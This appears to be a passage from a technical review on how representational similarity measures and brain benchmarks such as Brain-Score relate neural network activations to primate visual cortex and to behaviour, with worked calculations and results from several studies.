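A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are equal numbers of trained and mixed pairs, and leave out the untrained ones. Suppose also that *within* each group, representational similarity is completely unrelated to behavioural similarity. The correlation between the two then depends only on how well each separates the groups:

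$$r = \frac{d'_{\text{rep}}}{\sqrt{d'^{\,2}_{\text{rep}}+4}} \times \frac{d'_{\text{beh}}}{\sqrt{d'^{\,2}_{\text{beh}}+4}}$$

The table's $d'$ of 2.5 for behaviour is invented, but it is consistent with a minimum of 1.68 across the behavioural measures.

| Measure | $d'$, trained against mixed pairs | Correlation from the grouping alone | Reported correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 3.73 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
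| CCA | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

With a behavioural $d'$ of 1.68, the grouping would still produce correlations of 0.57 for Procrustes and 0.17 for linear predictivity. So the untrained networks could account for nearly all of Procrustes's advantage, even if neither measure followed behaviour among trained networks. The calculation shows only that this is possible, and the real measures may well be related to behaviour within each group.

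Repeating the analysis on the trained networks alone would settle the matter, but neither the main text nor the appendix includes this. In the appendix, Bo and colleagues do test whether the choice of layer matters, using layers 60%, 70% and 80% of the way through each network. The resulting similarity tables correlated with those from the penultimate layer at 0.86 on average, but a consistent difference between trained and untrained networks could produce much of that correlation too. They acknowledge that they tested mainly coarse distinctions between models and leave finer ones to future work.

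Untrained networks are still worth including because Bo and colleagues want a measure that doesn't give high internal similarity scores to networks that behave very differently, as trained and untrained networks do. Linear predictivity, as they calculate it, often fails this test. But researchers rarely need a score to find out whether a network has been trained. They usually want to choose among trained networks, and the study offers little evidence on whether the score helps with that.

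Several of the behavioural measures depend on the networks' accuracy as well as on which mistakes they make. If two readouts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of images. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 20%, this happens on only 26% of images, although their errors are still unrelated. Kappa corrects for this at least partly, but the agreement score does not. Some of the behavioural difference between trained and untrained networks is therefore probably just a difference in accuracy.

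### Why training still improves the prediction of IT

Storrs and colleagues and Canatar and colleagues both found that training makes networks better models of IT, which seems to conflict with a $d'$ of 0.55.

The direction of prediction may explain most of the conflict. Brain benchmarks use the network to predict the brain, and an untrained network does this relatively badly. Bo and colleagues predict in both directions and average the two scores. Untrained networks can be easy to predict, because a few simple patterns account for most of the variation in their activations. Bo and colleagues report that trained networks predict untrained ones well enough to make the averages high.

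Suppose two trained networks predict each other with a correlation of 0.7, while a trained network predicts an untrained one at 0.9 and the untrained one predicts the trained one at 0.5. Averaging the two directions gives 0.7 for both pairs, even though the untrained network predicts a trained network less well than another trained network does.

Using the lower of the two scores instead would give 0.7 for the trained pair and 0.5 for the mixed one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* recommends this because an average can hide that one system contains information the other lacks. Bo and colleagues report only averages, so linear predictivity's poor separation of trained from untrained networks may partly result from averaging the two directions.

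### Tests that use only trained networks

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran an earlier test using only trained networks. They argued that a measure should respond only to changes that affect what a network can do. They tested CKA, Procrustes and three versions of CCA, but not linear regression, on image classifiers and on BERT, a language network.

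The first comparison was between BERT networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Such networks perform similarly, so their corresponding layers should score as similar. But a weighted version of CCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two networks than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA and Procrustes did better, although Procrustes distinguished layers only when they were four or five layers apart.

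Ding and colleagues then removed principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and tested how well a linear readout could still classify sentences as positive or negative. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between networks with different starting weights.

| Measure | Share of components removed before detection | Readout accuracy at that point |
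|---|---|---|
| Weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The original accuracy was 80% and chance was 50%, so CKA did not detect a loss of more than half of the readout's accuracy above chance. This is the weakness described earlier, that CKA mostly reflects the directions with the largest variance.

The main benchmarks took the most accurate representation in each collection as a reference and tested whether representations further from it also differed more in accuracy, using 30,480 examples in all. Procrustes performed consistently well. Some benchmarks measured accuracy on images or sentences unlike those in training, and on one set of these benchmarks, no measure did better than chance.

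This supports Procrustes without relying on untrained networks. We can infer little from it about linear predictivity, though CCA is closely related because it is also unaffected by any invertible linear map. Accuracy is also a coarse measure of behaviour. Two networks with the same accuracy can fail on different inputs, yet they would count as functionally the same in Ding and colleagues' main test.

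In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) did include linear regression and compared individual predictions. For each task, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They then correlated the similarity scores from each measure with how closely the networks' class probabilities agreed. The table gives their results for an image classifier (ResNet18), BERT, and GraphSAGE, a network that classifies the points of a graph.

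| Measure | Images | Text | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Procrustes | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| CKA | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| RSA | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

For images, the large advantage of Procrustes over regression has almost disappeared, as expected if it came mostly from untrained networks. For text and graphs, the geometric measures still do better. All the image correlations are low, perhaps because networks that differ only in their seed vary little in behaviour. Ten networks are also too few to distinguish 0.21 from 0.24.

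Klabunde and colleagues also trained groups of networks differently, for example by randomising some labels or altering the training images. They scored how well each measure identified networks from the same group, with 1 being perfect. For ResNet18, regression scored 0.91 with random labels and 0.94 with altered images, while Procrustes scored 0.72 and 0.71. Regression can therefore be sensitive to what an image network has learned. For BERT, however, it scored only 0.40 on both tests.

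Klabunde and colleagues calculate their regression score without a penalty or held-out data, so it may differ from linear predictivity as neuroscientists calculate it. Their benchmark still gives a reason not to apply Bo and colleagues' ranking to every comparison, because no measure was consistently best across all its tests.

### What the linear readout settles

Bo and colleagues define a network's behaviour as the decisions of a new linear classifier trained on one of its late layers. Using the same kind of classifier for every network makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show what the networks' own classifiers would decide. Majaj and colleagues' results support a linear readout as a rough model of how animals use IT, at least for the pattern of accuracy across tasks.

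Bo and colleagues note that a different readout could change the ranking of the measures. For example, if later areas read from only a few neurons, the responses of individual units would matter more, which could favour soft matching over measures that ignore rotation.

The linear readout may also have favoured CKA. Harvey and colleagues showed that CKA measures the average agreement between linear readouts when large weights are penalised. Bo and colleagues also defined behaviour with linear readouts, so some correlation between CKA and behaviour is unsurprising. CCA measures agreement between linear readouts too, but without penalising large weights, and it came last. This suggests that the readouts in the study relied mainly on directions with large variance.

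The small datasets may have contributed to this. The silhouette and outline sets have only 160 images each, while the layers have 768 to 4,096 units. With so few images, many readouts fit the training data perfectly, and standard training tends to find one that uses the strongest directions. A readout trained on far more images could also use weak directions, which regression and CCA can recover but CKA largely ignores. The gap between the measures might then be smaller, though nobody has tested this.

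*Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* makes the more basic criticism that the information new readouts can extract may have little to do with what the rest of the network uses. It therefore tests similarity measures against how a network's own performance changes when groups of units are switched off.

### How much similarity can guarantee

All these tests assume that a good measure of representation should correlate with behaviour. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) warns that one generally can't expect such a correlation. If two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classifier explains the whole difference. But networks that behave alike may have quite different representations.

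*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* develops this idea formally. It starts from the information about a task that a limited predictor can extract from a representation:

$$\text{usable information} = L_0 - L_1$$

$L_1$ is the lowest average loss the allowed predictors can reach with the representation, and $L_0$ is the lowest they can reach without it. If only linear predictors are allowed, a network may contain the answer in a complicated form and still have no usable information about it.

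The paper finds the best map of an allowed type from each of two representations to the other, measures how much variance each map predicts, and uses the lower result as the similarity score. Allowing only rotations gives a form of Procrustes. Allowing any linear map gives something close to linear predictivity, but without the ridge penalty. Allowing more flexible maps can never lower the score, which the experiments confirmed on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained networks. A score of 0.8 from a linear map is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than the same score from a rotation.

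The paper also proves that if two representations can reconstruct each other perfectly through the allowed maps, they are equally useful for every task that depends only on the input. In the linear case, every linear readout of one has an exact equivalent in the other. However, equal performance on one task does not imply that two representations can reconstruct each other. Two networks may recognise dogs equally well while only one of them represents the background.

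To test this, the researchers used *model stitching*. They fitted a map from a layer of one network to a layer of another, then ran the rest of the second network on the mapped activations. The stitched network's accuracy, divided by the second network's normal accuracy, measures how well the first network's activations can replace the second's. Nearly all pairs with representational similarity close to 1 kept more than 95% of their accuracy in both directions, but so did many pairs with low similarity.

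The relation therefore runs mainly from similar representations to similar behaviour, and a correlation describes such a one-way relation poorly. Very high scores on a measure could reliably indicate the same behaviour while the measure still correlated weakly with behaviour overall, because pairs with low scores can behave alike or differently. Bo and colleagues accept that networks can reach similar decisions in different ways, and they don't expect a measure to reproduce behavioural similarity exactly. A correlation of 0.30 therefore doesn't prove on its own that linear predictivity is misleading. High scores for pairs that behave differently are stronger evidence, and the pairs that combine a trained and an untrained network provide some evidence of this kind.

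The guarantee applies only to nearly perfect reconstruction, and it concerns what a suitable readout *could* do. Braun (2025), in *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal*, analysed networks whose layers compute only weighted sums and found that they can have similar representations but compute different functions, and can also compute the same function with different representations. This is compatible with the guarantee, because networks with the same representation can use it differently in their final layers.

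The stitching experiments are also limited evidence about behaviour. They covered only image networks trained with labels, and they never stitched a convolutional network to one of another type. They measured accuracy, so a stitched network could score as well as the original while making different mistakes. Stitching can also succeed for networks that have little in common. Smith (2025) reports in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, can be stitched into networks trained on ImageNet or handwritten digits.

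## Whether neural and behavioural scores agree when networks are compared with brains

Bo and colleagues compared networks only with other networks. Researchers who compare networks with brains give each network a neural score and a behavioural score. The two scores agree if the networks that predict neural responses better also make decisions more like a person's or a monkey's.

### Brain-Score's first results

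Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2018 that, across their networks, the behavioural score correlated strongly with the neural scores, at 0.86 for IT and 0.66 for V4. Because neither correlation is perfect, they argued that the neural benchmarks add information that the behavioural one lacks.

Much of this agreement probably comes from weak networks. The collection includes BaseNets, small relatives of AlexNet that Schrimpf and colleagues saved at various stages of training. Judging from the p-values they give for other correlations, the collection contains about 200 networks, and most of them are probably BaseNets. Barely trained networks tend to score badly on everything, so including many of them raises the correlation between almost any two scores.

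The paper also lists the scores of 25 individual networks, only one of which is a BaseNet. The lower two rows of this table show correlations recalculated from those scores.

| Networks | IT and behaviour | V4 and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection, as reported | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| The 25 listed networks | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| The 18 of these above 70% on ImageNet | 0.19 | −0.24 |

With only 18 networks, the true correlation between IT and behavioural scores could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The IT scores also cover a narrow range, from 0.559 to 0.606, so small errors could hide a real relationship. But some networks with nearly equal IT scores differ greatly in their behavioural scores. AlexNet scored 0.589 on IT and 0.245 on behaviour, while ResNet-101 scored 0.585 and 0.389.

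Accuracy could produce agreement between the two scores even if they had nothing else in common, because both tend to rise as a network gets better at recognising objects. Write $r_{NB}$ for the correlation between the neural and behavioural scores, and $r_{NA}$ and $r_{BA}$ for their correlations with ImageNet accuracy. The correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of accuracy is

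$$r_{NB\cdot A} = \frac{r_{NB} - r_{NA}\,r_{BA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{NA}^2)(1-r_{BA}^2)}}$$

Schrimpf and colleagues report that networks' accuracy correlated with their V4 scores at 0.68, their IT scores at 0.80 and their behavioural scores at 0.93. If all these figures describe the same networks, controlling for accuracy lowers the correlation between IT and behavioural scores from 0.86 to 0.53, and between V4 and behavioural scores from 0.66 to 0.10. A figure in the same paper shows lower correlations with accuracy, which would make the controlled correlations 0.68 for IT and 0.42 for V4. Accuracy therefore explains some, but not all, of the link between IT and behavioural scores in the full collection of networks.

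ImageNet accuracy correlated with the combined Brain-Score at 0.92 among networks below 70% accuracy, but there was no significant correlation among those above 70%. For the 18 listed networks above 70%, accuracy correlates with the IT score at 0.20 and with the behavioural score at 0.05. PNASNet, the most accurate network at 82.9%, had a behavioural score of 0.351, lower than ResNet-18's 0.364.

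### Agreement among later benchmarks

Brain-Score has since added many more benchmarks. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) used rank correlations to test whether these benchmarks put networks in the same order. Across 80 networks with complete results, the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was only 0.198. Correlations between neural and behavioural benchmarks were generally low and sometimes negative.

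The average covers every pair of benchmarks, including many with little reason to agree closely, such as a measure of receptive field size in V1 and a measure of human errors. Noise in each benchmark lowers the average further. Behavioural benchmarks agreed with each other much more than neural ones did, especially when they used the same images. Benchmarks for the same brain area, such as V4 or IT, agreed more with each other than with other benchmarks.

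Ahlert and colleagues also found that the overall Brain-Score followed behavioural scores more closely than neural scores. The average behavioural score explained 95.25% of the variance in the overall score, while the average neural score explained 33.33%. The two best networks overall ranked only 71st and 75th on neural scores. The benchmark gives neural and behavioural scores equal weight, but behavioural scores vary more between networks, so they largely determine the ranking.

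If these percentages are both squared correlations over the same networks, they imply that the neural and behavioural averages correlated at about 0.39, and that the neural averages varied only about a quarter as much as the behavioural averages. Missing results may distort these rough estimates, because the developers of many networks had not run the newer benchmarks.

Ahlert and colleagues then added two measures of human perception from outside Brain-Score. The first is how well a network predicts people's choices in the odd-one-out task that Avitan and Golan used, and the second is how closely the parts of an image that the network relies on match those that people rely on. Across 42 networks, odd-one-out scores correlated more with V1 scores than with IT or other behavioural scores, and the second measure did not correlate significantly with any other score. They say that most of the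 correlations in this comparison were not statistically significant. The sample was also small and repetitive, since 13 of the 42 networks were versions of MobileNetV2 and two other designs accounted for six each.

### What happens with more training

Networks downloaded from public libraries differ in design, training data and training method all at once, so it is hard to tell why their scores differ. Gokce and Schrimpf avoided this problem by training more than 600 networks themselves. They used ResNets, EfficientNets, vision transformers, ConvNeXts (a modern convolutional design), CORnet-S and AlexNet, and made 33 variants of ResNet18 by changing its width or depth. They trained the networks on ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million photographs chosen to reflect the objects people encounter, and on subsets of these datasets with as few as one image per category.

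They then fitted curves relating each score to the amount of computation used in training:

$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

$C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in units of $10^{13}$, so $10^{19}$ operations means $C = 10^6$. Both scores are fractions of the noise ceiling. As computation grows, the neural curve levels off at 0.48, while the behavioural curve approaches 1.

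| Training operations | Neural score | Behavioural score | Behavioural gain for each 0.01 of neural gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.019 |
| $10^{19}$ | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.038 |
| $10^{22}$ | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.076 |

Both curves rise throughout, but at different rates. Between $10^{19}$ and $10^{22}$ operations, the behavioural score rises by 0.21 and the neural score by only 0.04. In this range, a difference of 0.01 between two neural scores, which is easily within measurement error, corresponds to a substantial difference in behaviour. The neural score therefore stops being a useful guide to behaviour among large networks.

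The last row of the table is almost certainly an extrapolation. In a later paper, Gokce and colleagues define training computation as the number of images shown multiplied by the operations needed to process one image. A large ResNet needs roughly $10^{10}$ operations per image, so 100 passes through ImageNet's 1.3 million images take about $10^{18}$ operations. The largest transformers in the study probably needed between $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$. The data therefore support the widening gap up to about that amount of computation, but not the value of 0.60 at $10^{22}$.

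The prediction of near-perfect behaviour is even less certain. According to the curve, a network would need about $10^{32}$ operations to reach a behavioural score of 0.9, ten trillion times as many as in the table's middle row. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

The neural curve also averages scores for four brain areas, which improved by different amounts with extra computation. V1 and V2 scores gained least, V4 gained more, and IT gained most, though still less than behaviour. The average therefore levels off sooner than the IT score would alone. Part of the neural score also does not come from learning, since some untrained convolutional networks had neural scores well above zero, although every untrained network had a behavioural score close to zero.

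The same pattern appeared in networks trained without labels. When Gokce and Schrimpf trained ResNets with SimCLR, which learns by matching altered copies of the same image, the neural score again levelled off while the behavioural score kept rising. They also tested 94 networks trained by others, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from much larger image collections. These had better behavioural scores than networks trained only on ImageNet or EcoSet, but their neural scores levelled off at about the same point.

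A small dataset could create such a plateau, because a regression fitted to about 2,300 images can't recover everything a network has in common with IT. But Gokce and colleagues later found that neural scores levelled off on all eight of their datasets, some of them much larger, and with measures other than linear regression. The height of the plateau depended on the dataset and the recording method, so 0.48 is not a general limit on how well networks can match the brain.

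### Falling IT scores among the most accurate networks

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found a decline instead of a plateau. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, they plotted the scores of 104 networks from Brain-Score's website. On three sets of IT recordings, the best score that networks achieved fell as their ImageNet accuracy rose.

They then tested 135 networks on new recordings from face-selective parts of IT in two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs but looked at them from many positions, so the experimenters could map which parts of each photograph made the neurons fire. Linsley and colleagues fitted a regression to these maps and tested it on photographs left out of the fit.

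The trade-off appeared again, as a small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons as well as a much larger ResNet with 84.9%. This may be because, in the maps, the neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, while the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks often responded to the background.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the comparison to several hundred networks in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. EVA-02, which was more accurate than people on their version of ImageNet, predicted IT about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. They also split the networks into two groups by accuracy. In the less accurate group, networks with higher accuracy or more training data predicted IT better, but no feature of a network's design or training explained the differences in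 IT prediction within the more accurate group.

It is hard to tell whether IT prediction declines or levels off as networks become more accurate. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend along the best networks at each level of accuracy, while Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a curve to all of theirs. Gokce and Schrimpf also kept most of the training procedure the same, so a newer network could not do worse just because its developers had trained it in an unusual way. The evidence that higher accuracy no longer improves IT prediction is stronger than the evidence that higher accuracy makes prediction worse. The new recordings also cover only 28 photographs, and the recording sites were chosen because they respond to faces.

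None of this shows directly that networks with worse IT scores behave less like people, because ImageNet accuracy measures agreement with the correct labels rather than with people's answers. The most relevant evidence comes from an experiment by Linsley and colleagues, who trained six networks to classify images using the same regions that people use. Players of an online game had marked the regions that helped them recognise objects in about 200,000 ImageNet photographs, and the training penalised the networks when other regions affected their decisions more. These networks predicted IT significantly better than the best ordinary network in both monkeys.

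Training on human behaviour improved the neural score, just as training networks to match IT improved their agreement with people. Ahlert and colleagues found no significant correlation between networks' reliance on human-like regions and their IT scores, but they compared existing networks, which may all rely on regions quite different from those people use. The training experiment is better evidence of a connection because it directly changed which regions the networks relied on.

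### Decisions decoded from neurons

Yu Qian, Wilson Geisler and Xue-Xin Wei, in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used a measure that falls between a neural and a behavioural score. It compares the decisions a linear readout could make from a monkey's neurons with those it could make from a network. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, the method works as follows:

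1. Reduce each system's responses to the 25 directions with the largest variance.
2. Find the weighted sum of these directions that best separates the two categories. Its value for each image is the *decision variable*, which shows how strongly the system leans towards one category.
3. Correlate the two systems' decision variables across images of the same category.
4. Correct for noise by splitting each system's neurons or units into two random halves, then dividing the correlation between systems by the correlation between halves of the same system.

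Because of step 3, two systems score well only if they have trouble distinguishing the same cars from chairs. It isn't enough that both can generally tell cars from chairs. The final score is the average over all pairs of categories.

Qian and colleagues applied this to V4 and IT recordings from the two monkeys in Majaj and colleagues' experiment, which used 3,200 images in eight categories. The monkeys agreed with each other at 0.57, while 43 networks trained on ImageNet agreed with the monkeys at 0.29 on average. More accurate networks tended to agree less with the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and agreement.

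The decline is consistent but modest. The networks' agreement with the monkeys varied by only about 0.05 around its average. If that figure is a standard deviation, a network one standard deviation more accurate than average would score about 0.035 lower on that agreement.

| Compared with the monkeys' V4 and IT | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The other monkey | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
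| 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger collections | 0.24 |
| Raw pixels | 0.15 and 0.20 |

Some of the networks' agreement of 0.29 may come from simple properties of these artificial images. A linear readout of the raw pixels separated the categories with about 70% accuracy, partly by detecting the outlines of objects, and its decisions agreed somewhat with those decoded from the monkeys.

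The 0.57 figure comes from one pair of monkeys, so we don't know how much it would vary between other pairs. It also combines V4 and IT. When Qian and colleagues analysed the areas separately, the monkeys agreed at 0.63 for V4 and only 0.41 for IT. The decline with accuracy has broader support. It persisted when Qian and colleagues kept 10 or 50 directions instead of 25, and it also appeared in recordings from a monkey in Bashivan's experiment, where the correlation was −0.84.

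### Why the trends differ

In Gokce and Schrimpf's study, more training makes networks' choices more like people's. In another study, more accurate networks agree less with decisions decoded from monkeys. Both results can be true because the studies measure different things.

Human choices depend on the whole brain, but the decoded decisions come from 100 recorded neurons in each monkey, and the monkeys were only looking at the images. Qian and colleagues assume that a monkey would use the best possible linear readout of those neurons. If it uses a different readout, or relies on neurons the electrodes missed, its real decisions could differ from the decoded ones. A network could then become more like people while agreeing less with this sample of neurons.

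Accuracy also affects the two measures differently. In 2018, Schrimpf and colleagues compared PNASNet with people on 5,520 combinations of an image and a wrong alternative. People did clearly better on 34.75% of them and the network on only 3.88%, so most large disagreements were cases where the network failed and people succeeded. Correcting those mistakes makes a network both more accurate and more like people, but the similarity stops increasing once the network starts to succeed where people fail.

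This kind of improvement does not in itself raise decision variable correlation. If a network learns to move all cars further from all chairs, it makes fewer mistakes, but the order of the cars along its decision variable may stay the same or become less like the monkey's.

As described earlier, a difference in accuracy also limits error consistency (kappa). Qian and colleagues prove that if the accuracies of two systems differ by $d$, then

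$$\kappa \le \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

If people recognise 90% of some distorted images and a network recognises 50%, kappa can be no higher than 0.31. If the network improves to 80%, the limit rises to 0.80. Some reports that newer networks make more human-like errors may therefore be partly due to this higher limit. Qian and colleagues suggest that this is why networks trained on very large collections looked more human in earlier work.

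The choice of readout also affects how much networks appear to agree. Earlier studies averaged each network's probabilities over related ImageNet classes and found that networks agreed with each other far more than with people. Qian and colleagues found that this averaging raised agreement between networks by giving them a shared, strong preference for certain answers. When they instead trained a new linear classifier for each network, accuracy rose and the networks agreed with each other much less.

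The networks in the two studies also cover different ranges. Gokce and Schrimpf's collection runs from networks trained on one image per category to fully trained ones, and behavioural scores improve greatly over that range. Qian and colleagues used finished networks with accuracies of about 57% to 85%. In Brain-Score's 2018 list, behavioural scores had almost no relation to accuracy among networks above 70%. A study limited to such networks might find little improvement in behavioural scores even if it measured human choices.

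Studies also measure behaviour in different ways. *More Accurate, Less Human* counts how often a network gives the most common answer among ten human observers, whether or not that answer is correct. On silhouettes of objects, this agreement diverged from accuracy. Linsley, Feng and Serre note that many studies found that networks' decisions and errors became more human-like as accuracy rose. But they also found that, beyond a certain accuracy, networks relied less on the parts of an image that people consider important, so a network can give the same answer as a person while using different evidence.

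Researchers could separate these explanations by recording from monkeys while the animals face the same choices as people, then computing all the scores for one set of networks. The results would show whether the decoded decisions match the monkeys' actual decisions, and whether a network's IT score predicts either.

### Agreement that accuracy does not explain

Some recent evidence links neural and behavioural scores in a way that doesn't depend on accuracy. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied 162 networks using 22,248 photographs of objects. They described each network by 50 dimensions, each with high values for a group of images the network treats as similar, such as animals or food. They then measured how often each dimension reappeared in other networks and averaged the results for each network to get its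 *universality* score.

Networks with more universal dimensions better predicted both macaque IT ($r = 0.74$) and people's odd-one-out choices ($r = 0.76$). Universality was almost uncorrelated with ImageNet accuracy among the 101 networks whose accuracy was known (rank correlation −0.04).

These two correlations limit how far IT prediction and behaviour can disagree across the same 162 networks. If two quantities correlate with a third at $r_1$ and $r_2$, their correlation with each other must lie within

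$$r_1r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

Here the range for the correlation is 0.13 to 1.00, so networks that predicted IT better tended to predict these choices better, although the relationship could be weak. If universality were the only thing linking the neural and behavioural scores, the correlation would be 0.56.

Weak networks may again explain part of this result. The collection includes 25 networks trained for narrow tasks such as removing noise from images, and all 25 had low universality. Both scores come from the 50 dimensions, so they don't measure how well a network's full activations predict IT. The odd-one-out task measures which objects people consider similar, and a network could do well on it but still make different mistakes from people when recognising objects.

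Mahner and colleagues also examined nine networks that other researchers had trained further to match human similarity judgments. In eight of the nine, this training increased universality, and IT and behavioural prediction improved too. The result supports Linsley and colleagues' finding that making a network more human-like can raise its IT score.

For early visual areas, the evidence also favours a link between neural and behavioural scores. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) cites several studies in which networks whose early stages were more like V1 behaved more like people, and another study that extended this finding to V2. Its own experiment trained classifiers on the outputs of models of different visual areas. The one using the V2-like layer coped best with unusual images and agreed most with people. According to the paper, it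 is unclear whether the trend continues in deeper areas, or whether V1 or V2 prediction matters more.

Most of these studies build a brain-like early stage into a network, so they show what a particular design can achieve, not whether the V1 or V2 scores of ordinary networks predict their behaviour. In Gokce and Schrimpf's collection of networks, V1 and V2 scores changed least with training and behavioural scores changed most.

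### Reading times and brain responses to language

Studies of language usually measure behaviour by how long people spend reading each word. Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models in 2021 and found that those better at predicting the next word also better predicted both brain responses and reading times. But the brain scores came from the random splits that Hadidi and Feghhi later showed to be unreliable, so the study's evidence that neural and behavioural scores agree is weaker than it first seemed.

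As language models get larger, their neural and behavioural scores can move in opposite directions. In 2023, Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth found that larger models predicted fMRI responses to stories better, while Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that larger models predicted reading times worse. Oh and Schuler based their predictions on surprisal, which measures how improbable a word is according to the model. Readers tend to slow down at unexpected words, but a large model is trained on so much text that it assigns high probability to many words that still surprise people.

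In vision, by contrast, larger networks mainly improved on behaviour while their neural scores levelled off. The difference may come partly from how researchers obtain the behavioural score. Surprisal is computed directly from a model's predictions, so it matches human reading behaviour less well once the model predicts text better than people do. The fMRI score uses a regression, which can select and reweight whatever information in the model's activations matches the brain, and a larger model has more information to select from.

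## Why a good linear fit can leave behaviour unexplained

A network can predict a brain area's responses well and still make different decisions from the animal. The regression may miss the small part of the brain's response that determines the animal's choice. The network may also base its choices on features that the brain lacks, or contain the right features and not use them. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

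### When decisions depend on little of the variance

Suppose an animal tells cats from dogs by a weighted sum of the responses of 100 IT neurons, and this sum accounts for 5% of the variance in the neurons' responses. Suppose also that a network predicts the other 95% perfectly but can't predict the weighted sum at all. The network's $R^2$ is 0.95, yet its decisions need not correlate with the animal's. Taking the median over neurons doesn't help if the missing 5% is spread evenly, because every neuron then scores 0.95.

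The risk is smaller when the decision depends on more of the variance. If the regression misses a fraction $\epsilon$ of the total variance and the weighted sum accounts for a fraction $\delta$, then the fit to the weighted sum is at least

$$R^2_{\text{decision}} \ge 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\delta}$$

If a regression misses only 5% of the variance, it must predict a weighted sum that accounts for 20% of the variance with an $R^2$ of at least 0.75. But *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) puts high scores for macaque IT at about 50% of the variance. At that level, the regression could completely fail to predict a weighted sum that accounts for half the variance or less. This is the worst case, and a regression would usually predict the decision about as well as it predicts everything else.

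Cloos and colleagues used real recordings to show that synthetic data can reach a high similarity score before it contains the task variables. Mahner and colleagues provide a rough test with ordinary networks. They removed each of a network's 50 dimensions in turn and measured how much worse the remaining dimensions reproduced the network's similarities between images. This loss was almost unrelated to how often the dimension reappeared in other networks (median rank correlation 0.08). Yet the half of the dimensions that reappeared most often predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the other half (accuracy 0.42 versus 0.37, with chance at 0.33). How much a dimension contributes to those similarities is therefore a poor guide to whether it belongs to the half that better predicts human choices.

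However, the same half also predicted macaque IT better, which suggests that much of what raises an IT score is relevant to behaviour.

When Bo and colleagues compared networks with each other, linear predictivity correlated with behaviour at only 0.30. Its neglect of directions with little variance can't explain this low correlation. CKA gives even more weight to the directions with the largest variance, and it followed behaviour much better. If the readouts in that study had depended on directions with little variance, CKA should have done worse.

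### Features that the brain lacks

Brain benchmarks use forward predictivity, the prediction of neurons from network units. A network loses nothing on this score by having extra features. Suppose a brain area carries one signal $s$, such as an object's shape, and a network carries both $s$ and an unrelated signal $u$ of equal variance, such as the background. The network predicts the area perfectly. But if the brain decides by $s$ and the network by $s + 2u$, their decision variables correlate at only

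$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+2^2}} \approx 0.45$$

If both signals are normally distributed and each system chooses between two equally common answers, the two systems will agree on about 65% of images, compared with 50% by chance. Reverse predictivity, the prediction of network units from neurons, reveals the problem because the brain area perfectly predicts the unit that carries $s$ but does not predict the unit that carries $u$ at all, so the average is 50%.

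The extra signal matters only if the network's decisions depend on it. A new readout trained on enough images would not use the background if the correct labels depended only on shape. It might use the background if there were few training images, or if most of the cows stood on grass.

Muzellec and Kar measured reverse predictivity, or how well neurons in macaque IT predict a network's units, and found a large asymmetry with forward predictivity. Networks that predicted IT well often contained units that IT could not predict. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. Muzellec and Kar take this as confirmation that the networks really differ from the brain.

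The comparison between monkeys shows that a sample of IT neurons from one monkey can predict IT responses in another. On its own, it is weaker evidence about how much networks differ from IT. Both monkeys contribute a limited number of noisy neurons, so we should expect some symmetry between them, whereas a network contributes thousands of noiseless units. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* also warned that sampling few neurons may distort prediction from brain to model.

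In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) linked linear fit to behaviour. They recorded from 288 IT sites in two macaques performing 45 two-way object discriminations with 1,320 images, and collected choices from 80 people. They ranked the units of several networks, including AlexNet and a vision transformer, by how much of their variance the regression explained. The best-explained 10% of units predicted both human and monkey performance better than the worst-explained 10%. The IT neurons that another monkey's IT predicted best were also better at predicting human behaviour.

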